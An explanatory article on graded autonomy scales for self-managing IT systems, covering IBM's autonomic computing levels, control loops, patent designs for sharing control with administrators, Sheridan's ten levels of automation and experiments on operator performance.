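# Graded autonomy scales for self-managing IT systems and the roles they give human operators

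## What a self-managing IT system is and what an autonomy scale grades

A self-managing IT system is a computer system that installs, tunes, repairs and defends itself while people set its goals. IBM named the idea autonomic computing in 2001, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. The idea concerns the work of operators, meaning the system administrators, database administrators and reliability engineers who run IT systems.

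Builders of self-managing IT systems usually describe progress as a series of levels, from systems that operators run by hand to systems that run themselves under business policies. A level of automation is one step on such a scale, defined by how much of a task the machine does and how much the human does. At some point on most of these scales, the software begins taking actions instead of only recommending them to an operator.

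### The problem IBM named

Paul Horn, then IBM's head of research, presented the idea to the US National Academy of Engineering in March 2001. He published it that October in IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2001), a manifesto addressed to the whole industry. Horn argued that complexity had become the main obstacle to progress in computing, more than chip speed or storage density. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code. Some servers had hundreds of configuration options, and an administrator with thousands of machines might have minutes or seconds to find a good combination.

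Horn thought that hiring more people would not close the gap. Hundreds of thousands of IT jobs in the United States were already unfilled, and some estimates put the number of IT workers needed to support a billion internet users at over 200 million. Horn cited the telephone network as a precedent, because automatic switching in the 1920s let AT&T meet demand without running out of switchboard operators.

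Ganek and Corbi, in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003), gave the fullest version of IBM's cost argument. Among their figures:

- Companies spent one-third to one-half of their IT budgets on preventing crashes or recovering from them.
- For every dollar that went on buying storage, nine went on managing it.
- Administration made up 60 to 75 percent of the cost of owning a database.
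- Operator error caused about 40 percent of computer system outages.

This was IBM's case for its own programme, and the figures vary in quality. Those on crashes and operator error trace back to the Berkeley computer scientist David Patterson and colleagues. The storage ratio comes from an interview remark by a storage company's technology chief, and the database range comes from an analyst firm's profile of IBM's own database tools. *Practical Autonomic Computing* (2006), a later white paper that the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates wrote for IBM, puts labour at about 70 percent of IT budgets, based on a study that IBM commissioned.

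The operator-error figure matters most for the division of work between people and machines. Ganek and Corbi attributed the errors to systems that had become too hard to understand and to the pressure to make decisions in seconds, rather than to poor training. That is a reason to relieve operators of routine work, but it doesn't establish whether automated systems would fail less badly. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) expected self-management to reduce human error greatly, but also to magnify the consequences of any mistake people made in setting the goals. Such mistakes would be hard to trace, because a goal affects the system only indirectly.

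### Four properties of self-management

Kephart and Chess, both IBM researchers, define autonomic computing systems as those that manage themselves given high-level objectives from administrators. IBM divided self-management into four properties.

- Self-configuring: the system sets itself up from a description of the desired result. A new component registers itself, and the rest of the system adjusts to its presence. Without this, specialists could need months to install a large business application.
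- Self-healing: the system detects, diagnoses and repairs faults in its hardware and software. Serious problems could otherwise occupy a team of programmers for weeks.
- Self-optimising: the system keeps adjusting its own settings for speed or cost. A database product of the time could have hundreds of such settings, and few people knew how to tune them.
- Self-protecting: the system defends itself against attacks and against failures that spread from one part to another, using early warnings where it can.

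One of their examples, an automatic upgrade to an accounting system, shows several of these properties. The system installs five new software modules. Minutes later, its tests find faulty output from three of them, and it immediately returns to the old version (rollback). A diagnostic program then reads the log files, identifies the module at fault and sends a report to a software developer. The developer steps in only after service is safe, to fix the code, which the system cannot do itself.

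Many older programs already managed some part of themselves. Huebscher and McCann (2008), in *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, report that researchers were beginning to reserve the word "autonomic" for systems that show more than one of the four properties and change their decisions as conditions change.

### The control loop

All four properties rely on a control loop, like the one in a thermostat. Software called the autonomic manager runs the loop to control a managed resource, such as a server or database. *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004), a talk by the strategy director of IBM's programme, describes four steps. The manager monitors the resource and organises the data it collects, analyses whether anything needs to change, plans the change and executes it. The loop is also called MAPE, after the initials of these steps.

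Diao, Hellerstein and colleagues built such a loop for Apache, then the most popular web server, in *Managing Web server performance with AutoTune agents* (2003). Apache answers visitors through a pool of worker processes, each handling one connection at a time. The MaxClients setting caps the number of workers, and KeepAlive sets how many seconds a worker waits for another request before it drops a connection. More workers use more memory and processor time, while a longer wait leaves workers idle and lowers processor use. Administrators cannot set memory use directly, so they adjust these two settings instead.

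Doing this by hand took trial and error. The researchers wanted processor use at 50 percent and memory use at 60 percent. They began with MaxClients at 100 and KeepAlive at 2, missed both targets, and after several tries settled on 400 and 10. When they added requests for pages that the server had to generate on demand, both readings drifted from their targets and the researchers had to start tuning again.

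The autonomic manager does the same job in a five-second cycle. Suppose that memory use has climbed to 70 percent:

1. Monitor: the manager reads processor and memory use from the server.
2. Analyse: it subtracts each reading from its target. The memory error is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the server is using too much memory. The manager also keeps a running total of past errors, which gives weight to a small error that persists.
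3. Plan: it calculates new settings with the formula u(k) = K_P · e(k) + K_I · [e(1) + … + e(k−1)]. Here u(k) is the pair of settings for cycle k, and e(k) is the pair of errors. K_P and K_I are two-by-two tables of weights, the former for a fast response and the latter to remove errors that linger. A memory shortage calls for fewer workers, with KeepAlive adjusted to hold processor use near its own target.
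4. Execute: it sends the new settings to the running server, and five seconds later it measures again.

The weights come from a test phase. One program varies the two settings in slow waves and fits a linear model of how the server responds. Another uses the model to calculate weights that balance keeping errors small against avoiding large swings in the settings. Diao and colleagues also had to modify Apache, which normally read both settings only at startup.

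Starting from poor settings, the loop reached both targets in about 50 cycles, a little over four minutes. When the researchers added the heavier page requests, it recovered in 20 cycles, or 100 seconds, without a new model. This was a laboratory test with artificial traffic on one server. The manager receives only two numbers, so it might not distinguish a memory leak from a rush of visitors and could apply the same remedy to both. The administrator sets the 50 and 60 percent targets, which depend on business needs.

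### Policies and scope

The targets are an example of a policy, which is a rule or goal that people set to limit or direct what the autonomic manager does. *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing* (White, Hanson and colleagues, 2004) describes three forms. An action policy states the response, such as increasing the processor share by 5 percent if response time exceeds two seconds. A goal policy states only the result, such as a response time of no more than two seconds, and lets the manager work out how to achieve it. A utility function ranks all possible states by value, so the manager can choose the best one it can reach. As policies become more abstract, operators need to know less about how the server works internally, and the manager needs a better model of it. Many goals come from a service level agreement (SLA), which sets a target for a service, such as a maximum response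 time, and often a penalty for missing it.

A policy also needs a scope, which sets the resources the system may act on and the types of action it may take on its own. In a simple example from Telford, the system restarts a particular application on servers of one type if the application stops when it should be running. Even this was ahead of common practice in 2004, when most customers, by Telford's account, still relied on hand-set parameters and scripts.

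### Where an operator can stand in the loop

A person can take part in the loop at several points, and the point chosen affects what they have to do and what happens if they aren't paying attention. The table shows each point for the web server that is short of memory.

| Point of intervention | What the operator does | What happens if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Watches the readings and notices the shortage | The shortage continues |
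| Diagnosing | Receives an alert and finds the cause | The shortage continues |
| Choosing | Picks one of several remedies | The shortage continues |
| Approving | Accepts or rejects one proposed setting | The shortage continues |
| Vetoing | Can stop the new setting within a limited time, the veto window | The new setting takes effect |
| Being informed afterwards | Reads a report and can order a rollback | The new setting stays |
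| Setting goals | Decides the memory target and the scope | The loop keeps working towards the old target |

Advisory automation diagnoses and recommends but leaves the decision to act to a human. It covers choosing and approving, and it runs in an open loop, meaning that a human must act or approve before anything changes. In a closed loop the system carries out its own decisions without waiting for approval. A system with a veto window therefore runs in a closed loop, even though a person can still stop it, because silence counts as consent. (Usage varies: Huebscher and McCann keep "closed-loop" for a system that also rewrites its own decision rules in the light of results.)

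Kephart and Chess expected systems to move through these arrangements in order. Automated functions would at first only collect information for administrators, then suggest actions, and eventually make and carry out lower-level decisions as the technology improved and people came to trust it more. Ganek and Corbi illustrate what the last stage might look like with an application server that is about to freeze. The software compares live data with records of past problems, infers that the server's caches are too small, enlarges them without interrupting service, and reports the change to the administrator.

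Enterprise Management Associates found IT staff notoriously wary of systems that act automatically, "and rightly so", since a machine that makes decisions very fast can do damage just as quickly, and the staff then have to answer for it. Administrators also still need expertise when the loop is closed. Huebscher and McCann point out that they must step in when hardware breaks or a major upgrade is due, and must then quickly grasp what the system is doing and why. An operator who has spent months only setting goals may find that harder than one who reads the data every day.

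### Four things a scale may grade

An autonomy scale can grade a product feature, a single task, a whole system or an organisation. People often switch between these without saying so, but a high level for one is weak evidence of a high level for another.

Vendors tend to count features. According to Enterprise Management Associates, IBM had put more than 450 self-managing features into over 70 products by January 2006. IBM also awarded a technology mark to partners whose products contained at least two of its three components for logging, automated management and installation. Such a mark certifies what a product contains, but a customer can buy the product and leave every automatic action switched off.

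Grading by task means identifying who does one defined piece of work. In the Apache experiment, the software adjusted two settings in a closed loop while the administrator still chose the targets, so a single level for the whole web server would hide this split. The ten levels of automation from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's work suit this kind of grading. Grading by task requires someone to break the work into tasks and assign each to a human or a machine, which is routine in aerospace and car design. Koenig notes in a thesis on automating IT management that the field had not yet widely adopted such methods.

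A whole system is harder to grade because its parts can interfere with one another. IBM insisted from the start that the real benefit lay in self-management of the entire system, and compared partial automation to a heart that speeds up while breathing stays the same. White and colleagues likewise warn that a collection of self-managing components does not make a self-managing system. For example, a web server and the application server behind it may each request more machines when only one can have them. Both servers' managers may be following their policies exactly, but an operator has to decide which server gets the machines unless someone has written a rule for such conflicts.

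A scale can also grade an organisation. IBM's five-level model, which runs from Basic to Autonomic, covers a company's processes, skills and performance measures as well as its tools, and IBM's consultants used it to assess customers. According to Enterprise Management Associates, a company that handles each incident informally is at level 1 for its processes. To reach level 2, it must document its support procedures and start to adopt industry best practice, neither of which requires giving software permission to act.

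## IBM's five-level model and its timetable

IBM's consulting arm set out five levels of self-management in a white paper in October 2002. Ganek and Corbi presented the levels to technical readers in 2003, when Alan Ganek was the IBM vice president in charge of autonomic computing. In their account, companies keep the systems they already own and add self-managing functions step by step.

### What each level involves

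The table condenses their account of the system, the staff, the skills and the measures of performance at each level.

| Level | What the system does | What IT staff do | Skills they need | How the company measures them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Produces data from many separate sources | Set up, monitor and eventually replace each component | Deep knowledge of particular platforms | Time to fix problems and finish tasks, if it measures them at all |
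| 2. Managed | Gathers the data on fewer consoles | Analyse the data and act | A mix of skill levels, with a central team that assigns problems to specialists | Availability of systems; time to close trouble tickets and work requests |
| 3. Predictive | Monitors, links data from different components and recommends actions | Approve and start the actions | Knowledge across platforms, workload management, some knowledge of business processes | Availability and performance of business systems; SLAs met; customer satisfaction |
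| 4. Adaptive | Monitors, links data and takes action | Manage performance against SLAs | Setting service objectives for each resource and judging their effect on the business | Response times from end to end; efficient use of equipment; ability to cope with shifting workloads |
| 5. Autonomic | Manages its components under business rules and policies | Concentrate on what the business needs | Cost-benefit analysis, performance modelling, financial tools | Success of the business; how competitive its service levels are |

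Suppose an online shop's checkout slows down every Friday evening. At the basic level, the specialists for the web server, the database and the storage each check their own equipment, until one of them finds that the disks can't keep up. At the managed level, readings from all three appear on one console, so a single administrator can find the overloaded disks sooner.

At the predictive level, the software links the slow checkout to the disks, forecasts another slowdown next Friday and recommends moving some data to spare storage. An administrator approves and starts the move. At the adaptive level, the software moves the data itself to keep checkout times within the SLA, and staff check whether it succeeded. At the autonomic level, the software also compares the cost of the extra storage with the sales at risk, following the business's policy. People monitor the business process and change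 the objectives when necessary.

Performance measures change along with the tools. According to Ganek and Corbi, a company at the basic level treats its IT department as a cost centre and would rather pay for labour than invest in central tools. A company that judges staff by how fast they close trouble tickets gives them little credit for preventing problems, and it would have to change that measure before they gained much from automation.

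In the table, staff first give up the decision to act at level 4, but some software acts without approval at lower levels. Ganek and Corbi list load balancing and automated software installation among the tools of the managed level (level 2). A load balancer redirects traffic between servers without human approval, so a company at level 2 already runs some closed loops.

At level 3, where a person approves the software's proposed actions, IBM listed less dependence on deep skills as one of the benefits. Yet an administrator needs some of those skills to recognise a bad recommendation. A company that took full advantage of this benefit could end up with staff who approve whatever the software proposes, and the approval step would then add delay but little safety.

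### The step from advice to action

Ganek and Corbi set two conditions for moving from the predictive level to the adaptive level, where systems take the correct actions automatically. The technology has to improve, and people have to become "more comfortable with the advice and predictive power of these systems". The second condition makes the predictive level a trial period, during which administrators see enough good recommendations to stop checking each one.

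Ganek and Corbi set no test for when the trial is over, such as an accuracy rate or a minimum period, and they don't list actions that should stay with people. Administrators' comfort with the software can also be a poor guide to its safety. An administrator who has approved 200 good recommendations in ordinary weeks has learned very little about how the software behaves when a data centre loses power.

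In a 2006 white paper for IBM, Enterprise Management Associates advised companies to let engineers, as well as architects and designers, help choose the products and then test and deploy them. The firm argued that engineers would come to trust the system's decisions by working with it early, and that their front-line experience would improve the installation.

IBM also softened its description of the adaptive level. Ganek and Corbi's chart listed "minimal human interaction" at that level, but a year later the version in Telford's *The Autonomic Computing Vision* (2004) listed "balanced human/system interaction". Telford compared autonomic computing to the camera. Photographers in the 1970s wound the film with a lever. Motor drives later wound it for them, and after that they could choose between single shots, multiple shots and movies. In Telford's account, both automation and the user's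 control had grown. One weakness of the comparison is that a photographer sees the result of every picture, while an administrator may never look at most of the changes an autonomic manager makes.

### How administrators would hand over control

*Sharing System Management Responsibility with an Autonomic Manager* (Britton, Butler and colleagues, 2007), a patent application that IBM filed in March 2006, describes a mechanism for sharing the control loop between people and software. It centers on the manual manager, a person working through a console with the same connections as an autonomic manager. A server cannot distinguish a person's instructions from those sent by software, so an administrator can hand over one part of the job, or take it back, without rebuilding the system.

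The application describes partial autonomic managers, each of which performs only some steps of the control loop. In its main example, two of them share a loop with an administrator:

1. One partial manager monitors the resource and sends the symptoms it finds to the administrator's console.
2. The administrator analyses the symptoms and draws up a plan for the change.
3. Another partial manager receives the plan and executes it.

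None of IBM's five levels has a person do the analysis and the software act on it. At the predictive level, the software does the analysis and a person starts the action. Britton and colleagues let the administrator delegate any combination of steps, so a company could take many routes between manual and automatic operation.

Under full delegation, the administrator observes and can intervene. The console shows which symptoms the autonomic manager has recognised, which plans it has made, whether they succeeded, and how long they took. The administrator can take back some or all of the work, for instance to interpret unusual events that call for human pattern recognition, and the autonomic manager can then add the human response to its store of knowledge. The administrator can also require it to submit plans for approval before executing them, an option that IBM's Turbonomic product still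 offers. The software can also request help, and the design allows an autonomic manager to manage a manual manager, which would put a person under the direction of software.

A patent application shows what its inventors had designed but is little evidence of what customers used. The manual manager did appear in IBM's published architecture. Enterprise Management Associates lists it among the six building blocks and describes it as the place where staff define policies and delegate tasks. IBM's toolset of the time also included a web console for managing autonomic systems.

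Another patent filing, *Autonomic management of autonomic systems*, replaces the administrator's sense of comfort with a score. The system stores an indicator of how far its decisions deserve trust and updates it in a cycle:

1. The software monitors the managed system and recommends an action, along with a prediction of the outcome.
2. It checks whether an administrator carried out the action.
3. It compares the actual outcome with the prediction.
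4. It changes a point count in one direction if the two match and in the other if they don't.
5. When the count crosses a threshold, control passes to the automatic component.

The filing's main claims don't specify the sizes of the rewards and penalties, which greatly affect when the software takes control. Suppose that a correct prediction adds one point, a wrong one removes one, and the software takes control at 20 points. If its advice is right 90 percent of the time, it gains an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points per action and needs about 25 actions to take control. If its advice is right 60 percent of the time, it gains 0.2 points per action and needs about 100. With equal rewards and penalties, any software that is right more than half the time will eventually take control. If a wrong prediction removes ten points instead, the software has to be right more than 10 times out of 11 (about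 91 percent) for its score to rise on average.

The scoring has two other limits. It appears to depend on actions that an administrator chose to carry out, so bad advice that the administrator ignored might not lower the software's score. The score would then partly reflect the administrator's judgement, which is no longer applied once the software takes control. A plain count of hits and misses also treats a needless restart and a lost database as equal errors. Still, the filing gives a company a stated rule that staff can inspect and dispute before the software starts to act, which Ganek and Corbi's condition does not.

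### Ganek's forecast

According to *IBM Branches Out* (Taft, 2003), Ganek said in June 2003 that he expected much broader coverage of system components at the predictive level within a year and a half to two years. Some products were starting to approach the adaptive level, but he expected broad coverage to take "another three to five years". He put the autonomic level four, five or six years away "and beyond", though IBM was making progress on early versions.

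Ganek's forecast, counted from the date of the interview, put the predictive level between the end of 2004 and mid-2005, the adaptive level between mid-2006 and mid-2008, and the beginning of the autonomic level between 2007 and 2009. The forecast is hard to assess because he gave no figure for broad coverage and left the final date open. It also concerned separate components rather than whole systems.

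Nextgov's *IBM's autonomic goals* quotes Telford in 2004 as saying that available products could bring customers to levels 4 and 5 "in certain parts of the IT infrastructure". Telford's example was a pair of products on IBM's mainframes that measured how long transactions took and allocated more resources when performance fell. This was a closed loop with a narrow scope, like the one Diao and colleagues had built for Apache. IBM planned to bring the feature to two other lines of servers later that year.

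Other products of the time are harder to place on the scale. The Health Center in IBM's DB2 database, which IBM (2004) presented in a tutorial, alerted the user to unhealthy conditions, rated their severity and suggested remedies. Those functions match the predictive level, but it could also start corrective action on request, which is a step towards the adaptive level. Telford's lecture offered IBM's Electronic Service Agent as an example of self-healing and labelled it "fully automatic". The agent automatically detected a hardware fault, sent the symptoms to IBM for diagnosis and could have an engineer dispatched, but a person still made the repair.

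By January 2006, the period Ganek had given for the predictive level was over. Enterprise Management Associates reported IBM's progress as a list of outputs: the 450 self-managing features, 550 patent applications, more than 20 specifications submitted to standards bodies, more than 60 business partners and over 100 customer references. None of these figures shows how many customers were at each of the five levels. The customer references come closest, but a reference customer may have been using a tool that only sorts log files.

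The same white paper said the processes, standards and technology were still at an early stage, with many years of development ahead. It nevertheless urged companies not to wait three or four years for a more mature market. Because the paper also praised IBM's products as ahead of their marketing, its admissions of immaturity carry some weight.

Later assessments were less enthusiastic. In 2008, Huebscher and McCann found that researchers had designed a fair number of complete self-managing systems but had fully implemented very few. Calinescu wrote in *Reconfigurable Service-Oriented Architecture for Autonomic Computing* (2009) that even the latest deployments showed "only limited and isolated elements of autonomic functionality". In *Fulfilling the Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2010), Dobson, Sterritt and colleagues credited the field with many impressive achievements but judged that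 the original vision "remains unfulfilled".

The researchers who made these judgements did not measure the share of components at each level, and some were proposing their own remedies. Their judgements agree, however, and on that evidence adaptive operation is very unlikely to have become widespread by 2008. Individual products had reached that level, as Ganek had predicted. It is uncertain whether predictive tools achieved broad coverage by 2005, because nobody defined or reported that coverage.

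Calinescu, who had worked on a commercial system for managing data centres, gave three technical reasons for the delay:

- Components from different makers had different management interfaces, so builders had to connect each type separately.
- Developers tended to write the details of particular resources into the control software, which made it expensive to add a new type.
- Customers needed self-management most in very large systems, where it was hardest to build. Low-skilled staff could already run the small ones.

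IBM's Ganek and Corbi had acknowledged the first of these in 2003, when they wrote that no accepted standard existed for the sensors that read a component's state or the effectors that change it. In March 2005 an industry body approved a standard for managing components over the web. The first tools for developers appeared that November, after Ganek's date for broad predictive coverage had passed.

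Research on how people interact with autonomic systems also faded, although Ganek and Corbi had made the step to automatic action depend on people's comfort with the software's advice. In slides for a June 2011 conference keynote, IBM's Jeffrey Kephart sorted the most-cited papers on autonomic computing by subject. Studies of this interaction had never been common, and Kephart wrote that they "became extinct in 2006". IBM's advisory board of academics and industry experts had asked for more work on the subject.

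### What practitioners reported two decades later

The best later evidence comes from *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of software practitioners conducted between November 2020 and July 2022. Of the 355 people invited, 184 gave valid responses, and 100 of those had worked with self-adaptive systems. The term "self-adaptive systems" means much the same as "autonomic computing", although the sample also included people who build robots, vehicles and factory equipment.

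The researchers asked these 100 people how automated most of their self-adaptive systems were. Nineteen said fully automated, 31 said semi-automated, and 47 reported a mixture of the two. Two had no automation, and one wrote "fully-automated till first incident". So about two-thirds worked with at least some fully automated systems, and more than three-quarters worked with some semi-automated ones.

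The figures are counts of people rather than systems, and the researchers recruited respondents through their professional contacts. The questionnaire also didn't define "semi-automated". A respondent could have used it for software that recommends actions, or for software that acts alone in some cases and asks an operator in others. The answers therefore can't be converted into IBM's levels.

The respondents' descriptions of their systems are more informative. The most common type of adaptation was auto-scaling, in which software adds servers when demand rises and removes them when it falls. It had 33 mentions, while auto-tuning, which adjusts settings, had 28. Another 22 descriptions covered only monitoring and analysis, and some of these systems left people to fix the problems. One respondent's software monitored the memory, processors and disks of a group of servers and suggested fixes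 for staff to carry out.

Full automation therefore arrived mainly for narrow and familiar actions. Several respondents limited the actions in advance. One explained that users define every action, and "the system only decides if and when to apply these actions". Ready-made tools also helped, such as Kubernetes, an open-source program that runs applications across a group of machines and restarts them when they fail. Changes in business goals were a less common reason for self-adaptation than performance or routine tasks, which suggests IBM's fifth level was still unusual.

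The survey also tests the idea that trust grows out of experience with advice. Weyns and colleagues asked how practitioners make sure that they can trust their systems, and 91 gave usable answers. Extensive testing came up 58 times, monitoring and alerts during operation 27 times, and human supervision 22 times. One respondent kept supervision "until confident", and another relaxed it gradually after a system went live, much as Ganek and Corbi had foreseen. But most of the assurance came from tests before deployment and from alarms after it. (The question named testing and human supervision as examples, which probably raised both numbers.)

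Just over half of the practitioners said they faced risks at least sometimes when building such systems. One described how a series of automatic actions, each acceptable by itself, could cause an outage worse than the original fault. An administrator reviewing those actions one at a time might well have approved them all, so a good record on single recommendations doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

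### The objection that the levels are too narrow and too vague

Huebscher and McCann found IBM's model too narrow to define autonomic computing, because it dealt with one kind of traditional business system. Their survey also included battlefield radios, sensor networks and spacecraft, for which "IT staff" and SLAs mean little. They also found the distinctions between the levels too vague to capture the variety of systems researchers had built.

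Ganek and Corbi's text supports the charge of vagueness. In their chart, business policy guides the system only at level 5, and SLAs guide it at level 4. A page later, they say that business policies and priorities also guide it at level 4. The model also has no level between staff approving every action and the system acting without approval. A system that gives staff a limited time to veto an action before it proceeds therefore has no clear place in the model, although Sheridan's scale gives that arrangement its own step.

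Huebscher and McCann set aside levels 1 to 3, which they didn't regard as self-management, and sorted the remaining work into four categories:

- Support: self-management improves one part of a system, such as its network or its use of resources. They put a self-improving component of IBM's DB2 here, which learns faster ways to look up data.
- Core: self-management drives the main application from end to end, but without regard to business goals or SLAs. An example is a media player that adjusts sound and picture quality to the speed of the connection.
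- Autonomous: the whole system adapts to a difficult environment, but it doesn't measure its own performance against goals and adjust how it works. NASA's Mars Pathfinder, which had to carry out varied tasks on rough terrain, belongs here.
- Autonomic: the whole system takes account of human goals such as SLAs, and it also measures its own performance and adapts. They equated this with IBM's level 5.

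Huebscher and McCann called these categories "elements" rather than levels, and suggested a possible fifth for systems that rewrite their own decision rules. The categories apply more widely than IBM's levels, since they fit a spacecraft as well as a payroll system. But they are no more precise, and Huebscher and McCann admitted that some of their classifications were highly subjective.

The categories also leave out the operator's role, such as who approves an action or who can stop it. They grade only how much of a system manages itself and what kind of goals it follows. Huebscher and McCann dropped levels 1 to 3, which removed the boundary between advice and action that matters most to the people running the system. Their scheme suits a researcher classifying published projects, but it would be of little use to an administrator deciding whether to switch on automatic repairs.

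### The model as a planning aid

According to the 2006 white paper, IBM's consultants used the model to grade a customer's processes, tools, skills and benchmarks separately, and then listed the steps towards the next level. IBM sold this as a service called a Readiness Assessment, in which a specialist turned the customer's business goals into a detailed plan.

The model's most useful feature is that it grades each area separately, which shows a company what to fix first. Suppose a company has bought software that can add servers automatically, a level 4 tool, but has never written down when its staff should add them. Its processes are still at level 1. According to Enterprise Management Associates, a policy often begins as a technical version of a manual process that staff have already defined. Without the written process, nobody knows what to tell the software.

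The white paper advised companies to start with one problem that wasted a lot of staff time, such as finding the cause of faults. IBM reported that its services division had used a tool called the Log and Trace Analyzer to cut the time spent on this by 80 percent at its best sites. The tool collects events from different log files, links them and displays them to an administrator, so the saving did not require allowing software to act.

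The model can also remain useful as a plan despite its missed dates. A company that used it to document its procedures, combine its consoles and retrain its staff gained something from each step, whether or not it ever reached level 5. The vague borders between levels matter less for planning, because the company needs to know what to improve next and has little need for an exact grade.

The model's drawback is that every step up involves more automation, and IBM sold products and consulting to help customers take it. Enterprise Management Associates did tell companies to work out both where they stood and where they needed to be, so a company could choose to stop at the predictive level. A bank might reasonably let software add web servers on its own but require a person to approve any change to the database that holds its accounts. The five levels don't help the bank decide which actions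 to automate and which should need approval.

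## Sheridan's ten levels and the experiments on operators

IBM's model grades a company or a whole system, whereas the scale from Thomas Sheridan's work at MIT grades one decision at a time. A bank could therefore put adding web servers at one level and changing its accounts database at another. Psychologists have also run experiments to see how people perform as the level rises. Their volunteers handled simulated aircraft, power plants and robots rather than IT systems, but they had an IT operator's basic job of watching software do the work and taking over when it failed.

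### From undersea robots to a general scale

The levels come from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles from a distance. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and mechanical arms that a person works remotely. Sheridan and Verplank looked at how the operator's job changes with the degree of automation in tasks such as searching the seabed and recovering lost objects.

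Delay is one reason to give the vehicle's computer part of the job. A vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second. If the vehicle is three kilometres away, a command takes two seconds to arrive and a report of the result takes two more to return. An operator who guided every movement of the arm would spend most of the time waiting. Under supervisory control, the operator gives a larger instruction, such as "grip the pipe", and the computer makes the small corrections itself.

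How much to hand over is then a matter of degree. Most later writers use the version of the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases its ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does | Who makes the final choice | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Operator | Whatever the operator finds out |
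| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions | Operator | All the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Operator | The options that remain |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Operator | The suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Operator, by approving or refusing | The suggestion |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Computer, unless the operator objects | The plan, before it happens |
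| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Computer | What it did |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | Computer | What it did, on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to | Computer | What it chooses to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the operator | Computer | Nothing |

Suppose an undersea arm has to pick up a lost instrument and can approach it from a dozen angles. At level 1 the operator thinks of the angles, picks one and moves the arm. At level 2 the computer lists all twelve. At level 3 it shows only three, so the operator may not notice if the best angle was among the nine it left out. At level 4 it suggests one, and the operator has to think of any alternative unaided.

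At level 4 the operator still moves the arm, whereas at level 5 the operator only has to approve and the computer moves it. Approving takes less effort than doing the work, but it also gives the operator fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

Levels 2 to 5 are advisory automation in an open loop. The loop closes at level 6, where the computer acts unless the operator objects. Above level 6 the computer always makes the decision, and the levels differ only in when and what it reports to the operator. At level 8 it reports only when asked, so the operator has to suspect something first. At level 9 the operator's knowledge of the system depends on what the computer selects to report.

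The scale therefore measures different things at different levels: how options are supplied up to level 4, authority at levels 5 and 6, and reporting from level 7. Some ordinary designs fit two levels at once. Software might show an operator three remedies and carry out the top one after ten minutes if nobody has picked another, which combines level 3 with level 6. The scale also doesn't specify how long the veto window lasts, although an operator has much less control with ten seconds at night than with a full working day.

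The FAA, the US aviation regulator, included a list of automation levels in its 2003 human factors design standard. The standard's general rules appear to exclude level 10 for the systems it covers. Under these rules, designers must not remove the user from command, and they should provide a way to override the automation unless there is no time for a person to decide.

### Four stages, each with its own level

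A single level can still hide a good deal about a task. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided tasks into four types of function, each of which can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. A hospital can supply an example of each:

- Information acquisition: a monitor watches a patient and sounds an alarm at an abnormal heartbeat.
- Information analysis: a program combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
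- Decision and action selection: a program recommends a treatment.
- Action implementation: a pump delivers the drug.

The ten levels mainly describe the third of these functions. A high level of automation in one function doesn't require a high level in the next. A doctor can choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis, or diagnose the patient and let a program select the dose.

These functions closely match the four steps of IBM's control loop, but the 2000 model can describe arrangements that did not fit any of IBM's five levels. In the main example in IBM's 2006 patent application, the first and last functions were highly automated, but an administrator carried out the middle two with little automation.

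Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a method for choosing levels as well as describing them. They started from the view that automation changes people's work instead of simply replacing it, and can create new work in coordinating with the machine. A designer following the model picks a provisional level for each function, then first considers whether the people involved would have too much or too little to do, still know what the system is doing, and keep their skills. After adjusting the levels, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be.

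Suppose a program is right 99 times out of 100, both when it restarts a stalled application and when it deletes old backups. A needless restart takes a few seconds, so the designer can reasonably let the program restart applications without a person's approval. A wrongly deleted backup may be impossible to recover, so the designer could fully automate the search for old backups but leave the decision to delete them to a person.

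The method depends on knowing how each level affects people. The model doesn't include that knowledge, so it has to come from experiments.

### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, volunteers do a task with different degrees of automation. The researchers measure speed or accuracy while the automation works. Often they then switch it off without warning and see how well the volunteers continue by hand.

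The experiments also measure workload, usually with a questionnaire, and situation awareness, which means knowing a system's current state, understanding what it implies and anticipating what will happen next. In a common test of situation awareness, experimenters freeze the simulation and ask the operator about its current state, such as an aircraft's altitude or whether a valve is open. An operator who has lost this awareness is "out of the loop" and has to work out what is happening before doing anything useful. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) had already made this worry familiar.

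*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* by Mica Endsley and David Kaber (1999) reports an influential early experiment. While the automation worked, it helped volunteers most when the computer carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

Two of their other results are harder to fit into a simple rule. Letting the computer choose among options reduced workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Performance was worse when a person and the computer drew up the options together than when either did so alone. The volunteers may have spent their time comparing suggestions instead of acting on them, although designers often assume that a shared list keeps people involved with little drawback.

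Kaber and colleagues reported a clearer trade-off in 2000 from an experiment with a telerobot, a robot that people control from a distance. As automation increased, routine performance tended to improve and the volunteers reported much less workload, but they also lost situation awareness and did worse when they had to take over after a failure. The experiment used a single task, and the volunteers were students with no professional experience.

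### The lumberjack effect

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues restated and defended the findings of their group's 2014 meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, including the two above. DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when the computer takes on a higher level within a function or moves on to a later function.

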